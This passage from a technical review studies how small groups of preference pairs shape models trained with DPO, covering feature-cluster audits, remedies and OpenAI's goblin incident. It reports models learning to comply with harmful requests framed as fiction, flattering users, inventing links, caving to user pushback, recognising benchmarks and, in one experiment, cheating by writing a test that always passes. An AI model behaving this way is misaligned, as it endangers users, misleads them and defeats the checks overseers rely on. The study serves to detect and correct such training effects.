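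Movva and colleagues applied their SAE to text embeddings and mostly ignored the prompts. Here the features come from the model that DPO will train. Both views use groups of features that tend to be active together, because single features are often too narrow.

### Starting from the prompts

The prompt view compares chosen and rejected responses on prompts that have something in common. For pair $i$ and feature $f$, let $P_{i,f}$ be the feature's highest activation in the prompt, and let $D_{i,f}$ be its highest activation in the chosen response minus its highest activation in the rejected one.

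The method forms two sets of feature clusters. A prompt cluster $A_k$ contains features that are active on the same prompts. A response cluster $R_m$ contains features whose differences $D$ rise and fall together from pair to pair. Each pair then gets a score for each cluster:

$$c_{i,k} = \operatorname*{mean}_{f \in A_k} P_{i,f}, \qquad u_{i,m} = \operatorname*{mean}_{f \in R_m} \frac{D_{i,f} - \mu_f}{\sigma_f}.$$

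Here $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f$ are the mean and standard deviation of $D$ for feature $f$ across the dataset. The first score measures how strongly the prompt expresses $A_k$. The second measures how much more the chosen response expresses $R_m$ than the rejected one does, compared with a typical pair.

Finally, the method takes the set $S(k)$ of pairs whose prompts score highest on $A_k$ and compares them with all the others:

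$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \in S(k)} u_{i,m} \; - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \notin S(k)} u_{i,m}.$$

A large positive value suggests that DPO will make the model express $R_m$ more on prompts like these. For example, if $R_m$ consists of refusal features, a high value on requests for weapons could indicate a useful safeguard, but on ordinary requests for advice it would suggest that the model will become too cautious. An average over the whole dataset can't distinguish these cases.

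A pair can belong to several of these groups, because its prompt can score highly on more than one cluster. The method drops any feature that is active on fewer than 200 prompts, so it could miss a group of 100 pairs whose only distinctive feature appears nowhere else.

### Starting from the topic of the responses

The topic view divides the pairs into groups according to what the two responses are about, then tests which side the labels favour in each group. It uses 814 clusters of response features, $T_1$ to $T_{814}$. If $a^c_{i,g}$ and $a^r_{i,g}$ are the shares of tokens on which feature $g$ is active in the chosen and rejected responses, the total activity of a feature cluster is

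$$s_{i,m} = \sum_{g \in T_m} \big(a^c_{i,g} + a^r_{i,g}\big).$$

Each pair now has a vector of 814 totals. Bhalla and colleagues set aside the 5% of pairs with the least activity, scaled the remaining vectors to equal length, and ran k-means with 512 clusters. The median cluster $B_k$ has 401 pairs, about 0.15% of the dataset, and cluster sizes range from 28 to 2,025.

For the test, they use a different quantity, which counts the features that are active on more than 1% of the tokens in one response but not in the other:

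$$v_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|T_m|}\sum_{g \in T_m} \Big(\mathbf{1}\{a^c_{i,g} > 0.01\} - \mathbf{1}\{a^r_{i,g} > 0.01\}\Big).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The value of $v$ is 1 if every feature in the cluster passes the threshold only in the chosen response, and −1 if every feature does so only in the rejected one. The difference score is again an average inside the group minus an average outside it:

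$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \in B_k} v_{i,m} \; - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \notin B_k} v_{i,m}.$$

Clustering on $s$ and measuring preference with $v$ keeps the argument from being circular. Swapping the labels on a pair leaves $s$ unchanged and reverses the sign of $v$. Labels assigned by coin toss would therefore give the same clusters, but the average of $v$ in each would be close to zero. Clustering on $v$ would put pairs whose chosen responses refuse more in one cluster and pairs whose chosen responses refuse less in another. A test would then find a strong preference in both clusters, even with coin-toss labels.

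A drawback of this separation is that a topic cluster can contain opposing groups. In the earlier OLMo 2 example, a topic cluster would average the compliance and refusal pairs together, whereas Xiao and Aranguri's clustering keeps them apart.

### A worked example

Take a cluster of 400 pairs in which users ask for something illegal as part of a story, and a set of ten refusal features. In one pair, the chosen response goes along with the request and two of the features pass the threshold. The rejected response refuses, and eight pass. The pair's score is $(2 - 8)/10 = -0.6$. The whole cluster might look like this:

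| Where refusal features are more common | Pairs | Score per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected response | 240 | −0.6 |
| Neither | 100 | 0 |
| Chosen response | 60 | +0.6 |

The average is $(240 \times -0.6 + 60 \times 0.6)/400 = -0.27$. If the average in the rest of the dataset is +0.02, the difference score is −0.29.

Subtracting the outside average matters because most features may activate slightly more in chosen responses for reasons unrelated to the topic. For instance, chosen responses in Dolci are often longer, and longer responses can activate more features. According to *Olmo 3*, the 80th percentile of the length difference is 538 tokens for pairs labelled by an AI judge. Without the subtraction, hundreds of clusters could appear to reward the same features about equally.

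But the subtraction also hides any preference that is uniform across clusters. If chosen responses were more flattering by the same amount on every topic, the difference score for flattery would be zero in every cluster. Like the MMD witness, the score shows where something is unusually common, so a developer also needs the plain averages to see what the dataset rewards everywhere.

### What the statistical checks add

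A difference of −0.29 is more convincing in 400 pairs than in 28. The Welch statistic takes this into account by dividing the difference by its standard error:

$$z_{k,m} = \frac{\Delta_{k,m}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_{\text{in}}^2}{n_{\text{in}}} + \dfrac{s_{\text{out}}^2}{n_{\text{out}}}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $s$ is the standard deviation of their scores, inside and outside the cluster. In the example, $s$ is 0.44 inside. If it is 0.2 outside, $z$ is about −13. A test that assumed equal standard deviations would use roughly 0.2 for both groups and give −29, which greatly overstates the evidence. Welch's version avoids this by estimating the two standard deviations separately.

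A large $z$ can come from a small effect. With a standard deviation of 0.44, a difference of −0.29 in the smallest cluster and one of −0.034 in the largest both give a $z$ of about −3.5. The formula also treats the pairs as independent, although many share a template or a source. In the public viewer for the clusters, Goodfire recommends using $z$ to rank results and warns that its absolute size is inflated.

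For the split-half check, Bhalla and colleagues divide the data into odd and even rows, compute the difference score in each half, and keep a result only if both scores have the same sign. This filter is weak on its own, because there are 814 × 512, or about 417,000, combinations of feature cluster and topic cluster, and pure noise would give matching signs in half of them. Ranking the remaining results by the smaller of their two scores is more effective, since a result that depends on a few unusual pairs will have a small score in one half.

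Near-duplicates can still fall into both halves and confirm each other. This would be a serious flaw in a survey of public opinion, but it matters less here because the model will train on the duplicates too.

### How accurate the predictions were

The predictions matched the changes after DPO with an $R^2$ of 0.9 for the topic view and 0.58 for the prompt view.

The higher figure is limited evidence about minority modes because it is based on changes in clusters of response features, and the prominent clusters concern habits found throughout the dataset, such as formatting, stock refusal phrases and the tone of an assistant. The prompt view is closer to what an auditor of small groups needs, and its lower accuracy may be partly due to its small clusters (often about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs). The test prompts came from the dataset itself, so accuracy on new prompts could be lower.

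### Unsafe requests presented as fiction

The most serious finding is that, after DPO, the model was more willing to answer harmful requests with a fictional or hypothetical setting. In one training prompt, the user describes a world without ethics, casts the model as a rogue AI and asks it to find a dealer who can supply a substance in discreet packaging. The chosen response accepts the premise and the rejected one refuses. On a test prompt about how a character in a thriller had illegally modified a handgun, the model refused before DPO and tried to help afterwards.

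The same thing had happened with OLMo 2, where the trigger was a formatting instruction. Dolci, the newer dataset, contains the same conflict between labels that reward compliance and safety training that rewards refusal. Average rates of harmful responses rose after DPO in all four models that Bhalla and colleagues tested. Three used Dolci, and the fourth, a 70-billion-parameter model, used the Tulu 3 preference data.

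DPO also raised the four models' compliance on a test of harmless requests from 88–90% to 98–100%, a benefit that the rates above don't measure. The models had become more compliant in general, which helps some users but endangers others.

### Flattery, invented links, fish and benchmarks

The prompt view led to four narrower groups. Bhalla and colleagues wrote 100 test prompts for each and compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after DPO.

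| Behaviour | Measure | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering speculative physics | Rating of praise for the user, from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 |
| Inventing links on sensitive topics | Links that did not work | 37 | 412 |
| Writing an odd kind of fan fiction | Average of seven content ratings | 3.26 | 3.87 |
| Recognizing benchmarks | Benchmarks identified | 8% | 25% |

The physics test prompts contain nonsense equations and pseudo-profound ideas, and the model trained with DPO praised them more. The two training prompts printed in the paper are much more sensible. One user is confused by the double-slit experiment, and another complains that nobody will explain what a photon is. The chosen answers tell them that their confusion shows deep thinking or that their concern is "profoundly valid", but these answers also explain more than the rejected ones. The rejected answer about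 photons gives a short definition and then praises its own accuracy. Swapping the labels would discourage flattery but reward worse explanations, so rewriting the chosen answers without the praise seems better.

For links, a typical prompt asks for resources on the stigma of unemployment or on stereotypes in healthcare. The chosen response includes web addresses, and the rejected one only names organizations. After DPO, the model produced many more addresses, and almost all of those the researchers checked by hand were invented. The count in the table comes from an automatic check of whether each address worked, so it may include a few real pages that block such checks. Goodfire says the model learned the appearance of helpfulness. An annotator or AI judge who doesn't open the links would have little reason to mark such a response down.

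In the fan-fiction group, characters from existing films or television series relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen response is a detailed version of the scene, and the rejected one is a refusal. Most developers would probably consider the stories crude rather than dangerous, but the group is interesting, mainly because nobody would have written a test for it.

The benchmark group contains prompts that describe a research idea and ask which dataset would suit it. In the printed examples, both responses give the same correct answer. The rejected one gives only the name, such as "coco", while the chosen one adds an explanation that repeats facts about the dataset. The labels therefore seem to reward explaining an answer rather than recognizing a benchmark, though the model may have become better at recognition as a side effect. Recognition matters because a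 model that recognizes a test question might behave differently, or might have seen the answers.

### Four ways to change what the model learns

Bhalla and colleagues compare four remedies, using a formula for the model that an ideal training run would produce. If the labels reward several independent traits, and $c_j(x,y)$ measures how clearly response $y$ shows trait $j$, the formula is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \prod_j c_j(x,y)^{1/\beta}.$$

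Training multiplies the original probability of a response by one factor for each trait. Each remedy is meant to cancel the factor for an unwanted trait, and the researchers call this "explaining away" the trait.

*Data filtering* removes the examples that reward the trait. It can delete whole pairs or leave out only the words that show the trait.

*Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training prompt that explicitly asks for the trait, such as heavy use of bold text. The bold text in the response then follows from the instruction, so the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. Developers leave out the instruction when they use the model.

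*Activation steering* adds a vector for the trait to the model's internal states during training. The vector already makes the trait more likely, so training has less to change.

*Reward shaping* adds a number to each pair's margin in the DPO loss. If $m_i$ is the usual DPO margin (the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the original loss), and $q^c_i$ and $q^r_i$ measure the trait in the chosen and rejected responses, the new loss is

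$$L_i = -\log \sigma\big(m_i + \lambda\,(q^c_i - q^r_i)\big).$$

The strength of a pair's gradient is proportional to its weight, which is $\sigma$ of minus the number in brackets. At the start of DPO, $m_i = 0$ and every pair has the same weight, 0.5. Suppose $q$ measures refusal, $\lambda = -1$, and the two responses' values of $q$ differ by 2. If the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses, the added number is +2 and the weight falls to 0.12. If the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies, the added number is −2 and the weight rises to 0.88. The pair with the chosen refusal counts about seven times as much as the other, although both remain in the dataset.

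Reward shaping can therefore do more than cancel a trait. A larger $\lambda$ makes the model keep learning from refusal pairs long after it would otherwise have fit their labels. Filtering can only remove examples, so at most it stops them from counteracting the examples that push the other way.

### Results for safeguards

The table gives the average percentage of harmful responses on several safety benchmarks, with each remedy at the best setting the researchers tried. Filtering removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response refused most strongly compared with the chosen one.

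| Model | SFT | DPO | Filtering | Steering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 11.6 | 3.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 0.3 |

Reward shaping gave the lowest rate in all four models. It also preserved most or all of DPO's improvement on 17 reasoning and mathematics tests. For Llama, average accuracy was 40.4% after SFT, 43.4% after DPO and 42.5% with reward shaping.

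However, it also reduced compliance with harmless requests from 98% to 80% in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, lower than before DPO. Compliance also fell below its SFT level in Llama and Tulu 3. With filtering, compliance stayed between 93% and 98%, and all four models were still at least slightly safer than after SFT. A developer who cares about both safety and compliance with harmless requests might prefer filtering, or a gentler setting of $\lambda$. The 32-billion-parameter model, which the researchers trained with a moderate setting, still complied with 96% of harmless requests.

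Bhalla and colleagues first steered chosen responses towards compliance during training, expecting the model to compensate by learning to refuse more, but this weakened the model's response to the refusal vector. Steering rejected responses towards refusal worked better. In Tulu 3, it reduced harmful responses to 8.8%, compared with 17.9% for the original version. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers left it out of this comparison.

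Isolating a trait can be hard. In a separate experiment on formatting, the researchers tried to suppress bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and dashes one at a time. Reward shaping and removing individual words worked best, but suppressing one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. Detectors built from SAE features had fewer side effects but also suppressed the target less. The formula treats traits as independent, which formatting habits clearly are not.

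### Why the narrow behaviours remained

The same remedies barely changed the four narrow behaviours. Only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. Removing all 9,732 pairs with a web address in the chosen response (3.75% of the data) reduced the count from 412 to 354, which undid about 15% of the increase. The strongest reward shaping lowered the physics rating from 2.18 to 1.80, which undid 44% of the increase, but with 100 prompts this could be due to chance. Filtering out the benchmark cluster raised recognition from 25% to 28%, while reward shaping lowered it to 23%.

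Bhalla and colleagues tried two filters for fan fiction. One removed the whole prompt cluster, 0.3% of the pairs, and the other removed the 0.1% containing particular keywords. The scores were 3.91 and 3.83, compared with 3.87 for the unfiltered data. On this evidence alone, the cluster would appear to be a false positive.

The researchers then adapted their search to data without preference pairs, ran it on the instruction data, and found a much larger cluster of the same stories. The model had already learned the genre during SFT, which fits its score of 3.26 before DPO. Other preference pairs could then strengthen the genre without mentioning ponds or fish, for example by rewarding vivid writing or compliance with unusual requests.

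The formula for the ideal model shows how this can happen. Suppose the SFT model writes the story 60% of the time and declines otherwise, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. If general pressure towards compliance multiplies the odds by four, they become 6 to 1, and the model writes the story 86% of the time. If the starting rate were 1%, the same pressure would raise it to only about 4%. Deleting the fan-fiction pairs from the preference data does not change the starting rate or the general pressure.

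An auditor who finds a mode in one training stage should therefore search the earlier stages before concluding that the mode has no effect. Bhalla and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly by removing the larger cluster and repeating SFT.

The size of the group may also matter. In another experiment, the researchers used reward shaping to encourage poetic language in about 6,400 creative-writing pairs, 2.4% of the dataset. The model's stories and poems improved by 40 Elo points on a creative-writing benchmark, and its answers to other prompts hardly changed. When the researchers encouraged playfulness in all the pairs, average accuracy on the reasoning tests fell by up to 10.7 points. The poetic model's accuracy stayed within about one point of the ordinary DPO model's at every strength they tried. This suggests that a small part of the dataset can support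 a targeted change, although this group was eight times as large as the fan-fiction cluster and much easier to define.

### Traits planted in 5% of prompts

Bhalla and colleagues also tested the remedies on five traits they had planted themselves, so they knew the source of each. The traits were formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence, avoiding conflict, and working the word "goblin" into answers, which refers to a real incident with OpenAI's ChatGPT. For each trait, they rewrote about 87,000 responses in the instruction data and generated new responses for 13,680 preference pairs, roughly 5% of each dataset. In each new pair, the chosen response showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral.

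The models picked up every trait. The goblin version mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to test questions, which were mostly about mathematics, logic or science. All four remedies reduced the traits, often substantially. Removing individual words was less reliable for broad traits such as formality, which no short list of words can capture.

The researchers had to plant the traits at both stages. Changing the preference data alone produced the traits only with more aggressive training, which damaged the model's general abilities. Even 13,680 perfectly consistent pairs had little effect on a model with almost no prior tendency to show the trait. This supports their explanation of the fan-fiction result, since DPO seems to amplify existing tendencies much more easily than it creates new ones.

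Goodfire says the audit also identified the planted goblins. The paper's experiment is a better test of the remedies than of the search, because the researchers already knew which traits to look for and built a detector for each one from responses written to show it. The planted groups were also about 50 times as large as many of the natural prompt clusters. To measure how well the search works, someone could plant a trait in 0.1% of the pairs and ask an analyst who doesn't know the trait to find it.

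### A learned behaviour without a cluster

DPO on Dolci can also change a model in ways that no group of pairs explains. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that the models answered correctly, then told them their answers were wrong. Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

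Bhalla and colleagues had found almost no change in sycophancy across 15 tests. They used a different model, and only one of their tests involved asking the model whether it was sure, so their average could easily hide a change of this kind.

The dataset appears to contain no conversations in which the assistant gives in to a user who is wrong, though these would be the obvious source of sycophancy. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn, and a text search found 11 in which the user corrects a fact. In most of those, the user asks for missing information and both responses supply it. When Blank and colleagues used Xiao and Aranguri's probe to remove up to 60,000 pairs, sycophancy fell only slightly.

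They traced the change to the models that wrote the responses. In 125,000 of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. In the same test, the larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training only on these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and training with their labels reversed produced 0.6%. Across 15 new datasets, each with a different pair of models writing the responses, the log of the ratio of the two models' rates predicted the trained model's rate with an $R^2$ of 0.76.

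Neither clustering method is likely to detect this, because the difference is too subtle to see in one pair and the same two models wrote responses on many topics, which spreads it too widely to stand out in one cluster. Recording which model wrote each response is more useful here, and so is testing those models before they generate data. Training on only the other main part of Dolci, where GPT-4.1 selected from the responses of 23 models, produced less than half of the increase.

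## ChatGPT's goblins: a style that spread from 2.5% of responses

In late 2025 and early 2026, ChatGPT increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, whatever the subject of the conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for an optional personality that accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI had to find the cause of a habit that had already appeared in its product, whereas Bhalla and colleagues had planted theirs. The original source in OpenAI's case was also a reward signal rather than a fixed set of examples.

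### From a verbal tic to the "Nerdy" personality

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming. A word that went from 4 to 11 uses per 100,000 responses would also have risen by 175%, and few users would notice it.

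The habit may be older than GPT-5.1. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, published the same week as OpenAI's account, reports that some users had been noticing the creatures for at least a year.

A larger rise came with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, when some users complained of seeing "goblin" in almost every conversation. This time, OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were especially common in responses to users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". Its system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation) told the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The published parts of the prompt don't mention creatures.

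### The arithmetic of concentration

Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. All the other responses, 97.5% of the total, produced the remaining 33.3%. The ratio of mentions per response is therefore

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.34} \approx 78.$$

An average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as an average response from the rest of ChatGPT.

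An overall word count can't distinguish a large change in a small group of responses from a smaller change in all of them. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, which takes its figures from OpenAI's chart, reports that goblin mentions under the Nerdy personality rose by 3,881%, or about fortyfold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If all personalities had started at the same rate and only Nerdy, with 2.5% of responses, had changed, total mentions would have risen by just 97%. Doubling the rate for every personality would have produced nearly the same total. Distinguishing the two cases requires a breakdown by personality.

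OpenAI reasoned that if the model had picked up a general internet trend, the creatures would have been spread more evenly. It could find the group without embeddings or clustering because it already knew which personality had produced each response. Breaking down a suspicious behaviour by the available records (personality, language, product, source model) takes little work, so it makes sense to try it before more elaborate methods.

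Knowing where a habit is concentrated doesn't explain what caused it. A prompt that asks for playful language might lead the model to mention goblins even without special training. OpenAI had to look at the rewards to find out whether training had encouraged them.

### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from the model's reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The task had to be the same because some subjects tend to produce both more creature words and higher scores. A request for a fantasy story, for example, might produce many goblins and also be easy to answer well.

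The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out in the audit. It gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with higher scores for creature words in 16 of them. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more would favour creature words about 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation even if the audit was that small.

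The comparison doesn't show that the word itself raised the score. Playful answers may have scored well for their tone and happened to contain more goblins. A simple check would be to replace "goblin" with a neutral word in the same answers and score them again. Either way, training on those scores makes the model more likely to mention goblins.

The audit also depended on having a word to search for. *The goblins are the paperclips* (2026), a forum post, argues that people noticed this side effect only because it involved a single noun, and that most others, such as a change in how often a model uses its tools, will be harder to see. That point is sound. The post also guesses that rewards often affect behaviour outside their intended setting, but one incident is weak evidence for this. An auditor could run the same comparison on features from a sparse autoencoder instead of words, and so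 check thousands of possible habits without guessing them first.

### How the habit reached other personalities

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the reward also affected responses without the prompt, OpenAI tracked creature words during training with and without it. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same relative proportion without it.

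This is compatible with the 78-fold difference, because a habit can spread widely and remain concentrated at its source. For example, if mentions rise from 1% to 10% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.1% of the others, both rates increase tenfold, but mentions are still 100 times as common in Nerdy answers.

In everyday use, however, the change in mentions varied widely by personality. PC Gamer reports increases of 737% for Quirky and 265% for Friendly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while mentions fell under Efficient and Professional. The chart doesn't directly contradict the training measurements, because they cover different things. It suggests that the habit spread most to styles that resemble Nerdy, although Quirky and Friendly may have had their own rewards for playful language.

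OpenAI describes a second way for the habit to spread, a feedback loop through reused outputs:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the answers that the model generates during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as SFT examples.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet that model used the words more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. By then, use of the words no longer depended on the Nerdy setting, where they had been rewarded.

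### A controlled test with smaller models

The incident prompted an experiment that helps separate these two routes. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer 10,000 user prompts from Tulu 3's instruction data, using a system prompt that combined the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt with an instruction to mention a goblin in every answer. They then used the answers for SFT with various system prompts and measured how often the trained models mentioned goblins under the training prompt and under others.

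| Goblin training | Mentions under the persona prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When the model was trained to mention goblins only under a persona, the habit was almost entirely limited to that persona. With the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt as the persona, the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under the others. But if the model had already learned to mention goblins somewhat without a system prompt, later training under a persona strengthened the habit under the other prompts too.

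This suggests that reused outputs may have mattered more than direct transfer from the Nerdy reward. Once creature-filled answers enter the general SFT data, the model learns them as ordinary behaviour, and further rewards under Nerdy can then reinforce them in all settings. The earlier training can even affect unrelated habits. When a model was first trained to mention goblins without a system prompt and then to flatter users under a persona, it also flattered them more outside that persona, and the gap in flattery between prompts fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

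Caution is warranted because OpenAI used reinforcement learning and much larger models. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on coding problems with a programmer prompt, it learned to cheat by writing its own test that always passed. It did this in 49.8% of answers under the programmer prompt and in 42% to 55% under three other prompts, including one with an instruction not to cheat. A rewarded habit can therefore spread to other prompts even when no outputs are reused.

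Zhao and colleagues explain the variation by how much a system prompt changes the model's usual character. Before any training, they measured the distance between the model's average internal states with and without each prompt. The greater the distance, the more a habit learned under that prompt stayed limited to it, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Like emergent misalignment, the goblin habit is a broad effect of narrow training, and this measure might give developers some warning of when such effects will spread.

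### A mode in a reward is not a share of a dataset

The 2.5% is a share of ChatGPT's responses, not of its training data, so it doesn't measure how large a group of examples caused the problem. In reinforcement learning, there may be no such group at the start, because the model generates its own examples and the reward determines which ones it learns from.

The formula for an ideal training run, given earlier in terms of separate traits, can also be written in terms of the reward $r$:

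$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose answers with a goblin receive an extra reward of 0.1 but are otherwise no better or worse, and $\beta = 0.05$. Training then multiplies the odds of a goblin by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. If the model mentions goblins in 0.1% of its answers before training, the rate rises to 0.7%. The final rate depends on the size of the bonus relative to $\beta$ and on how often the model mentioned goblins to begin with.

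Reusing outputs weakens the limit that $\beta$ places on drift, because the next model has a different starting point. If SFT on the new answers gives the next model a starting rate of 0.7%, the same reward raises it to about 5%, and a third round raises it to 29%. Real developers don't train only on the previous model's outputs, so these numbers are only an illustration of how a small bonus can have a large effect after several generations.

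Unlike the goblin answers, the 5,200 flattery pairs in the earlier example are in a fixed dataset, so their number doesn't grow when the model flatters people, and a developer can find and delete them before training. Deleting goblin answers during reinforcement learning would leave in place the reward that produces them. Once the answers enter an SFT dataset, they become an ordinary minority mode that remains even after the reward is removed, so a developer has to deal with both the reward and the answers in the dataset.

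A preference in a reward can also be very hard to see. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which a trait, such as a preference for one animal over another, passed from a judge to a model through the judge's scores. In two settings, the part of the reward that differed between judges carried the trait, though it made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance. Removing that part stopped the transfer, but the model still changed as much in other respects.

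### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Readers discovered it when OpenAI published the prompt on GitHub. Gizmodo notes that it appeared there twice.

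Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped after Nerdy's retirement, but this doesn't mean the model changed. If Nerdy's users had switched to other settings and seen goblin mentions at the usual rate for those settings, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%.

PC Gamer calls the Codex instruction a "band aid", and there is some evidence that an instruction can suppress a learned habit without removing it. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse them. The prompt cut its acceptance rate from 100% to 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none.

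Filtering by keyword has the opposite problem, because it removes too much. OpenAI searched for other overused creatures and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Deleting every example with "frog" would mainly have removed useful answers, perhaps about biology or children's stories. The other words have ordinary uses too. For example, "troll" appears in advice about online abuse, and "pigeon" in "pigeonhole principle". A more careful filter could remove an example only when the creature appears in the response and is unrelated to the prompt, but it would still miss the same style of joke about a creature not on its list.

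Another option is to keep the personality but limit its spread to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues penalised changes to the model's behaviour when it has no system prompt. They tested this on goblin training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", from which the habit normally spreads easily. In Qwen3-4B, the penalty lowered goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56% to 61%. The same approach might have let OpenAI keep a playful Nerdy personality without affecting other users, though nobody has tested it on a model as large as OpenAI's.

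OpenAI doesn't report what share of its reinforcement learning used the Nerdy reward, how many SFT examples contained creature words, or how often the retrained models mention goblins. It also changed the reward and the data together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Separating them would take four training runs from the same starting point: one with the original reward and data, one with only the reward removed, one with only the data filtered, and one with both changes. If filtering the data alone removed most of the goblins outside the Nerdy personality, they would have spread there mainly through reused outputs. If the goblins returned during reinforcement learning despite the clean data, direct transfer from the reward would be enough to explain them.

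## Annotators who disagree: minority preferences inside a single reward

Preference data usually pools the choices of many people, and a reward model learns a single score for each response from all of them. When a small group of annotators consistently wants something different, its preference pairs form a minority mode. Unlike the goblins or the invented links, these pairs may be worth keeping, because the annotators may be right about what they need. The 18% of Community Alignment annotators who prefer paragraphs to lists are one such group. Little is at stake for them, but other groups would be harmed more if the reward model ignored their preferences.

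*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college and is trained on customer feedback. Perhaps 80% of the customers have high incomes. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This makes the answers slightly better for the majority, but low-income students lose information they need to plan how to pay for college.

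A student's income is an example of hidden context, which is information that affects an annotator's choice but never reaches the reward model. The annotator's identity, the instructions they received and a lapse of attention can also be hidden context.

### How votes lose the strength of a preference

Let response A leave out the grant and response B mention it. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A by 1 unit of utility and 20% prefer B by 10. On average, B is better by

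$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2.$$

If everyone votes for the response they prefer, A wins 80% of the votes. The Bradley-Terry model then needs $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.8$, which gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

The reward therefore favours A. If the minority preferred B by 100 units instead of 10, the average would favour B by 19.2, but the votes and the reward would stay the same. The gap between the two rewards depends on how many people prefer A, not on how strongly people feel. DPO has the same problem because it uses the same formula.

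Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited samples, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of the average utilities. Ordinary preference learning gets the order right if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response's utility. The grant example doesn't meet this condition, because the value of the information depends heavily on who is reading.

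Ratings would preserve some of the missing information. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), PRISM's participants scored responses from 1 to 100, whereas Community Alignment's annotators only picked the best of four. Turning PRISM's scores into preference pairs discards the size of the differences. Averaging the scores would keep that information, but it assumes that a ten-point difference means the same to everyone.

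### Borda count

With more than two responses, a reward model doesn't simply follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. For a set of responses $\mathcal{A}$, the Borda count of response $a$ is

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b),$$

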